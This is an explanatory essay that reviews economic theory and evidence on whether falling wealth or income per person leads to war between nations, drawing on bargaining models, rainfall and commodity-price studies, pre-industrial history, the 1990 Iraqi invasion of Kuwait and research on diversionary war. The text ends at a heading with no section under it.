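# Does falling wealth per person lead to war between nations?

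## The claim and how it can be measured

Poverty is a familiar explanation for war. The usual example is the Second World War, which followed the Great Depression. The usual reasoning is that when the people of a country become poorer on average, they or their leaders become more willing to take things from others by force. Some economists and political scientists accept a version of this, while others have found that countries fight more when their economies are growing. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, and part arises because people use the same words for different claims.

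The strongest version of the claim is that a fall in wealth per person makes a country more likely to go to war with another country. In this version, the fall itself raises the risk, rather than other problems that tend to come with it, such as a weak government or a violent neighbor, and the effect is large enough that restoring growth would prevent some wars. Anyone who argues that prosperity keeps the peace relies on something close to this.

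### Versions of the claim

A country can become poorer in absolute terms, when its people have less on average than they used to, or in relative terms, when it loses ground to its rivals, even if its own people are getting richer. Suppose two countries start with the same income per person, which then grows 1 percent a year in one and 5 percent a year in the other. After twenty years, people in the slower country are 22 percent richer than they were but have less than half the income of people in the faster one. This situation might well lead to war if wars come from fear of a rising rival, but it should not if they come from hunger and unemployment.

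Low income is also different from falling income. Ethiopia is poor, but the World Bank's *Highlights from Chapter 1* (2026) puts its economic growth at 8 percent in 2026. The same table shows that output in Japan, a rich country, shrank by 0.2 percent in 2024. A researcher who finds that poor countries see more fighting has learned something about Ethiopia's situation but very little about Japan's.

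The claim is about war between nations, but the best-known research connecting poverty with violence is about civil war, and a government can face a rebellion at home without threatening anyone abroad. It also matters whether a country starts a war or is attacked. An economy in collapse may tempt a stronger neighbor to invade, in which case decline has led to war even though the impoverished country attacked nobody.

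Four two-way choices make sixteen possible claims, and evidence for one only weakly supports the others. The strong form above specifies falling income and wars between states, but not whether the decline is absolute or relative, or who attacks whom.

### Wealth and income per person

Wealth per capita is the value of a country's assets divided by its population. The fullest estimates come from the World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024), which covers 151 countries from 1995 to 2020. They include produced assets such as factories, roads and machines, natural resources such as farmland, forests and oil, the skills and labor of the workforce, and what the country owns abroad minus what it owes there. In 2020, the workforce made up about 60 percent of the world total, produced assets 32 percent and natural resources 8 percent.

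GDP per capita is a year's output divided by population, so it measures a flow, whereas wealth is a stock. In a household, the flow is yearly pay, and the stock is the house, the savings and the members' ability to earn. GDP and wealth can move in opposite directions. For example, a country that fells a forest and sells the timber adds to its GDP but reduces its wealth.

The World Bank illustrates this kind of loss with an invented country that owns only farmland and oil. Because hectares and barrels can't be added together, the Bank weights each asset's yearly growth in quantity by its share of total value and combines the results into one index. Between 1995 and 2020 the country's farmland grows from 50,056 to 53,918 hectares, while its oil reserves shrink from 279,169 to 250,966 barrels. Oil makes up roughly two thirds of the value, so real wealth falls from $262 billion to $250 billion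 at constant prices, a loss of about 5 percent. At each year's prices, the value of the same assets rises from $71 billion to $252 billion, so inflation and higher oil prices can completely hide the depletion. If the population grows, the loss per person is larger than 5 percent.

Even so, nearly all research on war uses GDP per capita, because every country produces GDP estimates and few measure their wealth. The Bank's series also covers only 25 years, a period with too few wars between states for anyone to say much about their causes. The standard lists of wars go back to 1816, and economic historians have reconstructed GDP for many countries across much of the time since then.

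Using GDP per capita in place of wealth per capita does some harm, though how much depends on the version of the claim being tested. GDP is probably the better measure for testing whether hard times make leaders reckless, because slumps put people out of work and cut tax revenue within months, and GDP registers that quickly. It is a poor measure of slow erosion in what a country could produce or mobilize in thirty years. About 15 percent of the countries in the World Bank's accounts had rising GDP per capita between 1995 and 2020 while their wealth per capita fell, and a test that relies on GDP would count them all as getting richer.

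Population matters as much as output in either measure. If a country's output grows 2 percent a year while its population grows 3 percent, after ten years output is 22 percent larger and the population is 34 percent larger. The average person is then about 9 percent poorer (1.22 / 1.34 = 0.91), even though the economy has not had a single year of recession. Population growth is also why sub-Saharan Africa's stock of buildings, machines and infrastructure grew by 129 percent between 1995 and 2020 but by only 17 percent per person. The World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* forecasts that the combined output of low-income countries will grow by about 5.4 percent a year from 2026 to 2028, and their output per person by about half that.

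### Which countries have grown poorer

Real wealth per person worldwide rose by about 21 percent between 1995 and 2020 on the World Bank's figures, and GDP per person rose by about 50 percent. Wealth per person fell or barely changed in 27 of the 151 countries covered, and most of those 27 are low-income. Many are in sub-Saharan Africa, where wealth per person has been falling since 2010 as people have used up natural resources faster than they replaced them.

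More than 40 percent of the countries with declining wealth are also on the Bank's list of places suffering from fragility, conflict and violence. Average wealth per person in the listed countries rose only from $15,650 in 1995 to about $15,970 in 2020, while elsewhere it rose from $103,000 to $128,000. This may partly support the claim, but the Bank suggests that violence instead holds back wealth, by stopping people from building things, keeping children out of school and speeding up the stripping of resources. The list is also partly a list of countries at war, so it is linked to war by definition.

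More recent figures exist for income only. According to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), published in June, a quarter of developing economies will end 2026 with lower income per person than in 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic. The share is a third among low-income economies and half among fragile and conflict-affected ones.

Relative decline is much more widespread. Nearly half of developing economies have not narrowed their income gap with the richest countries since 2019. The World Bank does not expect developing economies other than China and India to regain their 2019 position relative to rich ones until after 2028, although it forecasts that their income per person will rise by 1.3 percent in 2026. So developing countries have typically grown slightly richer this decade while falling further behind rich ones. Fragile and conflict-affected economies have fared worse.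 Their income per person is not forecast to grow in 2026, and relative to that of rich countries it is forecast to be more than 15 percent lower in 2028 than in 2019.

Some of the correlation between falling incomes and war arises because war lowers incomes. The conflict in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping in 2026, and the World Bank cut its growth forecasts for about two thirds of the world's economies. In a press release, the World Bank (2026) said it expected growth in the Gulf economies directly affected to drop from 3.9 percent in 2025 to almost nothing. Comparing falling incomes with wars for that year would show a strong correlation, mostly because of the damage war does. A usable test has to look at incomes before the fighting started, and preferably before people began to expect it.

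The strongest military powers are not growing poorer in absolute terms. For 2026 the World Bank forecast growth of 2.2 percent in the United States, 4.2 percent in China and 0.8 percent in Russia, and each country's output is growing faster than its population. If falling wealth caused a war between great powers in the near future, it would most likely be through decline relative to other countries.

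### What counts as a war

Most statistical research on the subject uses lists from the Correlates of War project. Its founders, David Singer and Mel Small, wanted a definition of war that researchers could apply to any conflict since 1816 without arguing about each case. *The COW Typology of War*, by Meredith Reid Sarkees, sets out the current rules.

A war is sustained combat between organized armed forces that kills at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months. The threshold excludes civilian deaths and massacres of people who cannot fight back. An interstate war needs regular forces from at least two recognized states. Each participant must have lost at least 100 troops or sent at least 1,000 into active combat, which excludes token allies. A civil war takes place inside one state, with the national government as one of the parties and effective resistance on both sides. Wars between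 a state and an outside group that is not a recognized state, including most colonial conquests, form a separate category.

These boundaries can affect results. Sarkees notes that when the project changed its treatment of outlying territories, thirty conflicts moved from the category of wars outside the state to that of wars within it, including the Kurdish war that began in 1961 and the Tigrean war of 1978. Excluding colonial wars matters more for the question of wealth. Some of the richest and fastest-growing countries of the nineteenth century fought many wars against peoples whom the project does not count as states, and a study limited to interstate wars will leave those out.

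Interstate wars are rare, so researchers often study the broader category of militarized disputes. *Militarized Interstate Disputes, 1816–1992* (Jones, Bremer and Singer, 1996) defines these as cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses force, short of war, against another state's government, forces, property or territory. The current list, the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, runs to 2014.

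Disputes give researchers many more cases than wars do, but they range from verbal threats to border battles that kill hundreds. A government that makes more threats in bad years may never intend to fight. A finding about disputes is therefore evidence about war only to the extent that disputes and wars have the same causes. The older dispute records also contain many coding errors, so some political scientists have compiled their own corrected list.

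The project also records which state initiated each war. This helps distinguish attackers from victims, although the state that moved its troops first is not always the one that wanted the war.

### The bargaining model of war

War destroys lives and property, so in principle both sides could do better by agreeing in advance to the division that fighting would produce. Political scientists call this the bargaining model of war. James Fearon gave it its best-known form in 1995, and it has become the most common starting point for theories about why wars happen.

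If two countries both want a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would cost each of them 10, then war is worth 50 minus 10, or 40, to each. Any peaceful split that gives each country between 40 and 60 is better than war for both. That range is 20 wide, which is the sum of the two countries' costs. Since war always costs something, some acceptable split always exists.

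If one country becomes poorer, it can afford fewer weapons, and its chance of winning might drop to 30 percent. War is then worth only 20 to it and 60 to its opponent, so both prefer peace if the poorer country gets between 20 and 40. If the two had been sharing the territory equally, the stronger one will demand a bigger share, and the poorer one does better to give way than to fight. The decline changes the terms of the peace but does not by itself cause a war. Need doesn't either. A hungry country may want the territory more, but it would still rather get the same share without a battle than after one.

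Anyone who believes that falling wealth causes war therefore has to explain why the two sides fail to reach the deal. This can happen in three main ways, and falling wealth could in principle lead to war through any of them.

The first is private information. Each government knows more about its own army and determination than its opponent, and each has a reason to exaggerate them. If both sides in the original example believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning, each will insist on at least 60, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. An economic shock might make such misjudgments more common by leaving each side unsure how much strength the other has lost.

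A second possibility is the commitment problem, in which a peaceful deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it. A country that expects to weaken may then prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Fearon also discussed disputes over prizes that nobody can divide, such as a holy site. Few real disputes are like that, and the political scientist Robert Powell later argued that these disputes are actually commitment problems.

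Lastly, the people who decide on war may not be the ones who bear its costs. The model treats each country as a single actor, which is its least realistic assumption. Suppose a leader bears none of the war's costs and expects a war to keep him in office, which is worth 15 to him. He will accept no less than 65, and the other side will offer at most 60, so they will not reach a settlement even though his country would gain from one.

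## Scarcity and the cost of fighting

### Less to lose and less to win

A farmer who joins a militia gives up whatever he would have harvested. After a drought, that is very little, so a commander can recruit him cheaply by offering food and a share of the loot. Most economic arguments that poverty leads to war rest on this opportunity cost of fighting, the output and income that people give up when they go to war. Around 2000, the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler used it to explain why civil wars break out more often where income per person is low. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, called this link the most robust finding of earlier research.

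The argument seems to carry over to states. A government with idle factories and unemployed young men can use both for war at little cost to the rest of the economy. In the bargaining model, a lower cost of war narrows the range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting, so they are more likely to fight if they misjudge each other's strength.

But a poorer country is also worth less to conquer. In the earlier example, the territory is worth 100, war costs each country 10, and both accept any split that gives each between 40 and 60. Suppose everything in the region loses half its value. The territory is now worth 50, war costs each country 5, and both accept any split that gives each between 20 and 30. That is still 40 to 60 percent of the total, so they have as much room to agree as before.

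Ciccone (2013), in *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict*, credits this objection to James Fearon, who made it in 2007. Many formal models of conflict have the same property. *Mutual Fears and Civil War*, a project summary from iiG, a research program at Oxford, describes models in which people divide their effort between producing things and seizing them. Richer people in these models do not seize less, because higher income raises both the cost of fighting and the value of the loot.

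Poverty may instead matter because it weakens governments. Fearon and David Laitin argued in 2003 that poor states have weak armies and few roads, so they struggle to put down rebellions that a richer state would crush early. The same weakness would make a poor country easier to invade and give its leaders a reason to avoid wars with other countries.

### Temporary and permanent losses

The objection is weak when the loss of income is temporary. Fighting costs output this year, while the winner keeps the prize for many years, so a single bad year lowers the cost of war but barely changes the value of the prize. Using a model in *Economic Shocks and Civil War*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009) concluded that the opportunity cost of fighting can explain why civil wars follow sudden drops in income, but not why poor countries have more civil wars.

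In a simple version of the argument, two groups share a country, and each normally produces 100 a year. A group that attacks by surprise wins with a probability of 0.52. Fighting destroys half of that year's output. The winner takes everything both groups produce in that year and every later one, and the loser gets nothing. Both groups value income a year from now at 90 percent of income today, income two years from now at 81 percent, and so on, so all future years together are worth nine normal years of income today.

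In a normal year, peace gives each group 100 now and 900 later, a total of 1,000. An attacker has a 52 percent chance of getting 1,900, which is 100 this year (half of the combined 200) plus 1,800 later. That chance is worth 988, so neither group attacks.

| | Value of peace to each group | Value of attacking first |
|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 1,000 | 988 |
| Output 30 percent lower this year only | 970 | 972 |
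| Output 30 percent lower permanently | 700 | 692 |

One bad year is enough to tip the balance, but a permanent loss of the same size is not. In general terms, let y be each group's output today, Y its average output, P the attacker's chance of winning, c the share of output that fighting destroys, and d the value of next year's income relative to today's. Peace holds if

y(1 − 2P(1 − c)) > dY(2P − 1)/(1 − d)

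The left side is what a group expects to lose this year by attacking, and the right side is what it expects to gain in later years. With the numbers above, the condition for peace becomes 0.48y > 0.36Y, so war breaks out if today's output temporarily falls more than 25 percent below average. If the fall is permanent, y and Y shrink together, and peace holds however poor the groups become. The formula also assumes that peace lasts after the current year. If people expect a later slump to bring war anyway, peace is worth less to them now, and a milder slump is enough to start a war.

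In this model, whether a slump leads to war depends heavily on the advantage of striking first. If P, the attacker's chance of winning, were 0.5, the right side would be zero and no slump could bring war. If P were above about 0.526, the groups would fight even in normal years. A 25 percent slump therefore causes war only when P is between 0.520 and 0.526, so hard times start wars only between groups that were already close to fighting.

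Chassang and Padró i Miquel extended their model to cases where each side has its own imperfect information about the economy, and found that mutual suspicion made slumps more dangerous. In the example above, suppose output is 20 percent below normal. Peace is then worth 980 and an unprovoked attack 978, so a group that feels safe does better by not attacking. But a group that waits and is then attacked has a 48 percent chance of winning, compared with 50 percent if both sides strike at once. That difference is worth about 38 because the prize is so large. Attacking therefore becomes the better choice once a group thinks the chance of being attacked is above 6 percent. In a normal year, the threshold is 24 percent.

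### Applying the model to states

Chassang and Padró i Miquel wrote about civil war, so applying their argument to wars between states extends it. An earlier version of their work, *Mutual fear and civil war* (2008), connects the argument to the security dilemma, a theory about states in which one government's efforts to protect itself frighten its neighbors into arming or attacking. But three of the model's assumptions fit states badly.

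In a civil war the fighters are often farmers or laborers, so a bad harvest reduces the income they give up by fighting. Most states fight with standing armies, whose soldiers would produce little even in peacetime. A slump also cuts the tax revenue that pays for fuel and ammunition, so it can make war harder to afford even while it makes labor cheaper.

Total victory is also rarer in wars between states than in civil wars. A rebel group that takes the capital may control the whole economy for decades, whereas a state that wins a war more often gains a province or a change of policy. A smaller prize brings the attacker less in later years, and a temporary slump then has less effect on the decision to attack.

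The model assumes that both groups suffer the same bad year, but output may fall in only one of two countries. Conquering its neighbor would then gain the poorer country as much as before, so with the numbers above, an attack becomes worthwhile after its output falls by about 16 percent rather than 25 percent. But the neighbor would lose so much in a war that it would rather pay the poorer country not to attack. A single payment of the right size keeps the peace until the poorer country's output has fallen by 50 percent. So if a slump in one country leads to war, something must have stopped the richer country from paying or the poorer one from accepting.

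### Rainfall and civil war in Africa

Because war lowers incomes, Miguel and colleagues looked for a cause of slumps that war could not influence, and chose rainfall. Farmers irrigate only 1 percent of cropland in the median country of sub-Saharan Africa, so dry years tend to be poor years. They used rainfall to predict economic growth in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, then checked whether this predicted growth was related to civil conflict. The method, called instrumental variables, is valid only if rain affects conflict through income alone. It would fail if, for example, heavy rain kept armies off the roads.

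The data cover 743 country-years, and in 27 percent of them a civil conflict killed at least 25 people in battle. When growth was 5 percentage points lower, the risk of conflict in the following year was over 12 percentage points higher, nearly half the average risk. The effect was not significantly different in richer or more democratic African countries.

Rainfall predicted growth only weakly, however, which can make the method's results misleading. The ordinary correlation between growth and conflict in the same data was small, and for the previous year's growth it had the wrong sign, with higher growth followed by more conflict. Miguel and colleagues thought that errors in African income statistics had probably hidden the true effect, but acknowledged that the wrong sign cast some doubt on this explanation.

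Ciccone (2011), in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, raised a more basic problem with how Miguel and colleagues measured rainfall, which was by its change from one year to the next. If a country gets 1,200 millimeters of rain one year and a normal 1,000 the next, that counts as a drop of 17 percent, although there was no drought. Rainfall usually returns to normal after an unusually wet year, so many of the drops in the data are of this kind. When Ciccone used the amount of rain in each year instead, he found that conflict was more likely two years after a wet year, and not significantly more likely after a dry one. In newer data up to 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and conflict.

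Miguel and Satyanath replied in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011). They showed that the effect of growth on conflict remained when they used rainfall amounts to predict growth, though it was slightly weaker and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also argued that there was no good reason to expect a wet year to cause a conflict two years later, whereas people often react strongly to a drop in what they are used to. In the newer data, they found that rainfall stopped predicting growth in Africa after 1999, possibly because more of the growth came from outside farming. If so, data from those years cannot show how income affects conflict.

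Ciccone returned to the question in 2013 with a test closer to the theory. He found that 1 percent more rain raised income by about 0.06 percent in the same year but had no effect after two years, so a dry year is a good example of the temporary loss that should make fighting more attractive. Using the original African data and two methods designed for temporary losses, he found that conflict became less likely after such losses.

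The two sides agree on the raw numbers but disagree about how to treat them, and the choice of data matters at least as much. New releases of the conflict and rainfall data correlated at only 0.85 and 0.89 with the versions Miguel and colleagues used. A result that depends this much on the data version is weak support for a general law, even for the African civil wars in the sample. The original study left wars between countries to future research. It did count a government as being in conflict when it sent troops to a civil war abroad, but joining another country's civil war is different from attacking a neighbor.

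### Farm prices and oil prices

World prices offer another test, because a small exporting country has little influence over them. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, studied 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007 and built a price index for each from its main exports. He found that when the prices of a country's farm exports rose by one standard deviation (a typical year's swing), a civil war was about 30 percent less likely to start. The result covers only conflicts with more than 1,000 deaths, the threshold for a war.

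This result, too, depends on a choice of method. Ciccone kept each commodity's weight in the index fixed over time, so the index moved only when prices did. An earlier study of the same data updated the weights as exports changed and found little effect. When Ciccone also updated the weights, the effect shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. He had good reason to prefer fixed weights, because political trouble can change what a country exports before a war breaks out.

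Ciccone cites a 2021 review by Graeme Blair and colleagues, which found that armed conflict becomes less common where local crop prices rise and more common where oil and gas prices rise. Farming employs many people, so higher crop prices give potential fighters a better living. Oil produces a lot of money but employs few people, so a higher oil price gives fighters more to capture without raising the incomes of many potential recruits. A study of 132 countries found that higher oil prices led to more conflict where the oil was on land and less where it was offshore, out of the reach of most rebels.

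This fits the simple balance between costs and prizes better than it fits the argument about temporary slumps. Commodity prices tend to stay high or low for a long time, and in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model a lasting change affects both sides of the balance equally. But the price studies suggest that the balance can shift permanently if the gains go mostly to workers or to whoever controls the oil well. By this reasoning, a country could become both poorer on average and more peaceful if it lost mainly the kind of wealth that others can seize.

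### Harvests before industry

Before industrialization, most people farmed and most wealth was land, so the link between scarcity and war should have been stronger then. In a long cold spell, the same land feeds fewer people, and people can increase their share mainly by taking land or food from others.

In 2007 David Zhang and colleagues compared reconstructed temperatures with counts of wars in past centuries and found that wars were more frequent in cold periods. *China’s Land-Use Changes during the Past 300 Years* summarizes their results for China, where war was most frequent in cold, dry times. Between 1620 and 1650, the Chinese population fell by 43 percent, or about 70 million people, through war, famine and epidemics. The number of wars differs between historical sources because their definitions of war differ, but the rises and falls over time look similar in all of them.

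*Climate change and the population collapse during the “Great Famine” in pre-industrial Europe* reports that a simple model, in which average temperature sets how many people the land can feed, tracks Europe's pre-industrial population quite well. This supports the idea that cold caused scarcity, but it is much weaker evidence about whether scarcity caused war. Wars also destroy crops and spread disease, so fighting probably caused some of the famine in the records.

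Counts like these also mix peasant uprisings with invasions. The fall of China's Ming dynasty in the 1640s involved both. Years of famine fed large rebellions by the poorest people in China, and one rebel army took Beijing in 1644. The Manchus exploited the collapse, invading from the northeast and conquering the country. Adding up all the wars of the period shows that bad times were violent, but not who attacked whom.

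The potato provides a cleaner test, because it reached the Old World from the Americas for reasons unrelated to local wars. In *The Long-run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400-1900*, Iyigun, Nunn and Qian (2017) mapped battles in Europe, the Near East and North Africa over five centuries. They compared how conflict changed after the crop arrived in areas with more and less suitable land, and found that potatoes reduced conflict for roughly two centuries. In a 2019 version, Iyigun, Mueller and colleagues describe the reduction as sizeable and permanent.

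The 2017 version attributes the reduction to fewer civil conflicts, so it is not evidence that better harvests reduced wars between states. The reduction is also hard to reconcile with the theory of temporary slumps, since potatoes raised food production permanently and should have made the land more valuable to a conqueror as well. One possible explanation is that families can leave potatoes in the ground until they need them, which makes them harder for soldiers to seize than stored grain. In that case, potatoes increased what peasants stood to lose by fighting more than they increased what others could take from them.

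Iyigun, Nunn and Qian also used records of battles from the same regions and centuries to study cooling. They found more conflict where temperatures had dropped, and a larger effect in places that had already cooled in the preceding period. The theory is about shocks like a single cold year, but decades of cold are closer to a permanent loss. The pattern fits a different account, in which people use up their stores and savings and then have to move or fight.

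Together, these studies make it likely that scarcity increased violence in farming societies. The evidence is strongest for violence within states, which is where the potato study found its effect. For wars between states, the evidence is only a rough correlation between cold centuries and the total number of wars, a count in which rebellions and invasions are hard to separate.

### How industry weakened the link

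Industrial growth reduced the share of income people spend on food and let countries with bad harvests buy grain from elsewhere. The rainfall studies show this change. Miguel and colleagues limited their study to Africa because they found no robust link between rain and economic growth in the industrialized countries, Latin America or Asia. Within a few years the link had faded in Africa too.

The economist Nils-Petter Lagerlöf put this history into a model. In an early draft, *War and genocide* (2006), parents divide their time between caring for their children and competing with other families for food. Competing produces no food, but a family that stops loses its share to the others. When there is less food per person, everyone spends more time competing, and the risk of war goes up. Better technology produces more food, which lowers the risk, but it also produces better weapons, so the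 remaining wars kill more people.

For a while, the two effects together can raise the average death toll from war. Suppose a region starts with a 50 percent chance of war each decade, and a war kills 1 million people, for an average toll of 500,000 a decade. If technology cuts the chance to 20 percent but raises the toll of a war to 5 million, the average doubles to 1 million. It falls below its starting level only when the chance of war drops below 10 percent. Early in the process, population also grows almost as fast as food production, so people remain hungry while their weapons improve.

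This matches the broad pattern of the twentieth century. Lagerlöf used a list of 218 wars and genocides from 1900 to 1987, in which annual deaths rose until the middle of the century and then fell, while incomes rose throughout. He designed the model to reproduce that pattern, so the match is not independent evidence for the model. The deaths were concentrated in a few episodes, mainly the two world wars, the Holocaust and communist rule in Russia and China, and many had nothing to do with war between states. In a richer version of the model, two governments choose whether to fight over a territory. Le Fur and Wasmer (2023), in *Conflict in Unified Growth Theory*, describe the version that Lagerlöf published in 2010 as an account of how the move from stagnation to prosperity reduced warfare between countries.

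Lagerlöf's main historical example is harder to reconcile with the idea that falling wealth causes war, because Germans were getting richer before the First World War and their growing economy increased their demand for resources. Between 1870 and 1913 Germany's population grew from about 40 million to 67 million, while France's grew only from 37 million to 40 million. From 1890 to 1913 energy use rose by 224 percent in Germany and 80 percent in France. German landowners wanted more farmland, and industrialists wanted regions rich in coal and iron ore. The industrialist Walther Rathenau said in 1913 that Germany should receive land until it was about as satisfied as its neighbors.

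Technology has since made some of those resources less important. Lagerlöf notes that oil replaced coal as a major source of energy and that nobody now fights over coalfields. More of the world's wealth now consists of skills, which armies cannot carry off as easily as grain or ore. This is partly why conquest has lost much of its value for rich states.

Oil still resembles farmland in some ways. It is valuable, it stays where it is, and an invader can run the wells with a few thousand workers. A country that depends on oil exports can also lose a large share of its income within months, as a farming society did after a failed harvest. If scarcity still causes wars between states, those wars are likely to involve oil exporters.

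### Iraq and Kuwait in 1990

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on August 2, 1990 is the usual modern example. Iraq had just fought an eight-year war with Iran, which left it with foreign debts that most estimates put at around $80 billion, including about $14 billion owed to Kuwait. Nearly all of Iraq's export income came from oil. In the first half of 1990 the price fell from about $20 a barrel to about $14, partly because Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates were producing more than they had agreed to within OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries.

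Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, complained that each dollar off the oil price cost his country $1 billion a year. That is about right for a country exporting roughly 2.8 million barrels a day, so the $6 drop cost Iraq about $6 billion a year, a large part of its export income. Saddam demanded that Kuwait cut production, cancel the debt and pay compensation for oil he accused it of taking from a field under their shared border.

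Kuwait had far more money per person than Iraq, large investments abroad and a very small army. Together the two countries held about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves. Iraq still had around a million men under arms and few civilian jobs to offer them if it sent them home, so its opportunity cost of fighting was unusually low. The slump had hit only Iraq, so the potential gain from seizing Kuwait was as large as ever.

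The same reasoning implies that Kuwait should have paid. Canceling the debt and adding several billion dollars would have cost far less than losing the country. The two governments negotiated in late July, and at about the same time OPEC met one of Iraq's complaints by agreeing on a higher target price and tighter production limits. The talks still broke down, and Iraq invaded a week after the OPEC agreement. Kuwait's leaders, like many other governments, seem to have thought that the Iraqi troops on the border were there to put pressure on the negotiations. They also had reason to doubt that a payment would be the last, because a neighbor that gets money by massing an army can do so again. These are the private information and commitment problems in the bargaining model. Iraq misjudged how the United States and its allies would react, and a coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in February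 1991.

Iraq's debt and the price of oil clearly mattered to Saddam, who described Kuwait's overproduction as a kind of war against Iraq. They may have mattered more by adding to his fear of being overthrown than by changing the cost of fighting, and he seems to have suspected that foreign governments were using the economy to bring him down. A 2026 classification of wars by motive does not list the Gulf War among those with short-run economic causes.

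Other cases also count against a simple economic explanation. In 1986 the price of oil fell by about half, a bigger drop than in 1990, and exporters such as Algeria, Nigeria and Mexico suffered badly but did not invade other countries. Iraq itself had started a much larger war when it attacked Iran in September 1980, a year in which its oil income was the highest it had ever been.

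## Hard times, unpopular leaders and extremist parties

If Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait partly because he feared losing power, Iraq's debts mattered through domestic politics as well as through the low cost of soldiers and the value of oil wells. Economic decline can change what a leader stands to gain from a war or bring a different leader to power. Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 is the usual example of what political scientists call diversionary war, in which a government in hard times starts a conflict abroad to strengthen itself. Nazi Germany is the usual example of a slump helping a warlike party take power.

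### What an unpopular leader could gain

People often support their leader more when the country faces an outside threat, a reaction known as the rally effect. Patriotism is part of the reason, and opposition politicians also tend to fall silent early in a crisis, so the public hears less criticism. George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51 percent to 90 percent in the two weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A leader who could count on gains like that would have a reason to provoke a crisis.

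Most rallies are much smaller. Murray (2017), in *The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, reviews the research, nearly all of it American. Early researchers looked mainly at famous crises and found gains of 5 to 7 percentage points. Later researchers used complete lists of cases and found smaller gains. Across all major US deployments between 1950 and 1984 that stopped short of combat, the president's approval did not change on average. In 41 crises between 1950 and 1985, it rose by an average of 1.4 points. Only full-scale wars consistently produced large rallies, and those rallies fade. George H. W. Bush's approval reached 89 percent after the Gulf War in 1991, but he lost the next election after a campaign dominated by the economy.

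A leader who expects no rally may still want a war. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity*, describe an argument known as gambling for resurrection, in which a leader who is about to lose power goes to war against poor odds because defeat would leave him little worse off. Suppose he has a 30 percent chance of winning. Victory would give him a 90 percent chance of staying in office, and defeat would certainly end his rule, so going to war gives him a 27 percent chance of keeping power. If he has an 80 percent chance of keeping power by staying at peace, he should avoid the war. He should still avoid it if a recession cuts that chance to 40 percent. If the chance falls to 10 percent, he does better by fighting, even though his country will probably lose.

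The argument depends on the assumption that a leader who loses a war loses only his office. Suppose that keeping office is worth 100 to him, losing it is worth 0, and losing it after a failed war and then facing prison or exile is worth minus 50. War is then worth 27 minus 35, or minus 8, so even a leader who is certain to lose the next election does better by leaving quietly. The gamble makes most sense for rulers who expect prison or worse however they lose power, as many dictators but few presidents do.

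### American presidents

Ostrom and Job (1986), in *The President and the Political Use of Force*, studied when US presidents after the Second World War used the armed forces as a political instrument, usually by deploying them without fighting. They modeled the president as a person with limited time and information who follows a simple rule, weighing conditions abroad, conditions at home and his own political standing. All three influenced the decision to use force, but domestic politics had more influence than the international situation. James and Oneal (1991), in *The Influence of Domestic and International Politics*, considered this result a serious challenge to the view that states act on their interests abroad.

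This supports diversionary war less than it may seem to. Ostrom and Job argued that presidents are more willing to use force when their approval is high, because popularity protects them if the operation goes badly. A president whose approval has collapsed in a recession lacks that protection.

*War Politics* (Hess and Orphanides, 1995) offers a theory that does connect recessions to war. In its model, voters care about how well a president manages the economy and how well he leads in war. They can see how the economy is doing, but they can judge his war leadership only if there is a war. Without one, they assume he would lead as well as a challenger, so he wins re-election if the economy is good and loses if it is bad. A first-term president with a bad economy therefore has a motive for war, because he can win only by showing that he is an unusually good war leader. A second-term president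 cannot run again and has no such motive.

The record from 1953 to 1988 fits the theory. *War Politics* (2004), a summary of the paper on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the chance of a conflict starting as about 60 percent in first terms with a recession and 30 percent otherwise. If recessions made no difference, a gap that large would arise about 5 percent of the time. But the period covers only 36 years. If, for example, 12 of those were recession years in a first term, a 60 percent chance would mean about seven conflicts and a 30 percent chance three or four, so the result would depend on three or four conflicts.

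Hess and Orphanides also counted any crisis in which US forces took part in violence, however brief. In *Economic Conditions, Elections, and the Magnitude of Foreign Conflicts* (2001), they argued that a president who cares somewhat about the public's welfare, as well as about re-election, will keep such conflicts small, and found that Cold War data fit this too. The invasion of Grenada in October 1983 fits this pattern. Ronald Reagan was in his first term, a deep recession had ended less than a year before, and 19 Americans died. But Murray found that case studies of Grenada and similar operations do not convincingly show that presidents ordered them to distract the public.

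Other researchers have found much less. James Meernik and Peter Waterman concluded in 1996 that domestic conditions had little to do with American uses of force, and called diversion a myth. Murray cites studies for and against a link between uses of force and presidents' approval or the election calendar. The evidence is more consistent for the economy, where four of the studies she cites find that a weak economy is linked to uses of force and two do not. *Diversionary temptations*, a 2003 doctoral thesis from MIT, may explain the difference. It reports that uses of force became slightly more common in recessions but less common when a president was unpopular for other reasons. The economic effect is small, and Murray concludes that diversion happens but is rare.

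### Leaders in other countries

The United States can send forces almost anywhere, so its presidents have more chances to start a small conflict than most leaders do. Leeds and Davis tested the theory on 18 rich democracies from 1952 to 1988 in *Domestic Political Vulnerability and International Disputes* (1997). They found no consistent link between a government's aggressive actions abroad and either economic decline or the timing of elections. They did find that other countries made fewer demands on governments in political trouble.

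Chiozza and Goemans used a broader sample of leaders from 162 countries, including dictators, between 1919 and 1992. Fear of losing office might lead to a crisis, and a crisis might cost a leader their office, so they estimated both effects together. Leaders who were more likely to lose office were less likely to start a crisis, and a higher risk of crisis made leaders more likely to lose office. Both results contradict the theory of diversionary war.

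The results for the economy are more complicated. Economic expansion made leaders more secure, and secure leaders started more crises. Among equally secure leaders, however, expansion made a crisis less likely. By the same reasoning, a slump makes a leader more cautious by threatening his job, while something else about bad times pushes him toward confrontation. The two effects partly cancel, which would help explain why simple comparisons of growth and conflict often find little relationship between them.

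### Why the studies disagree

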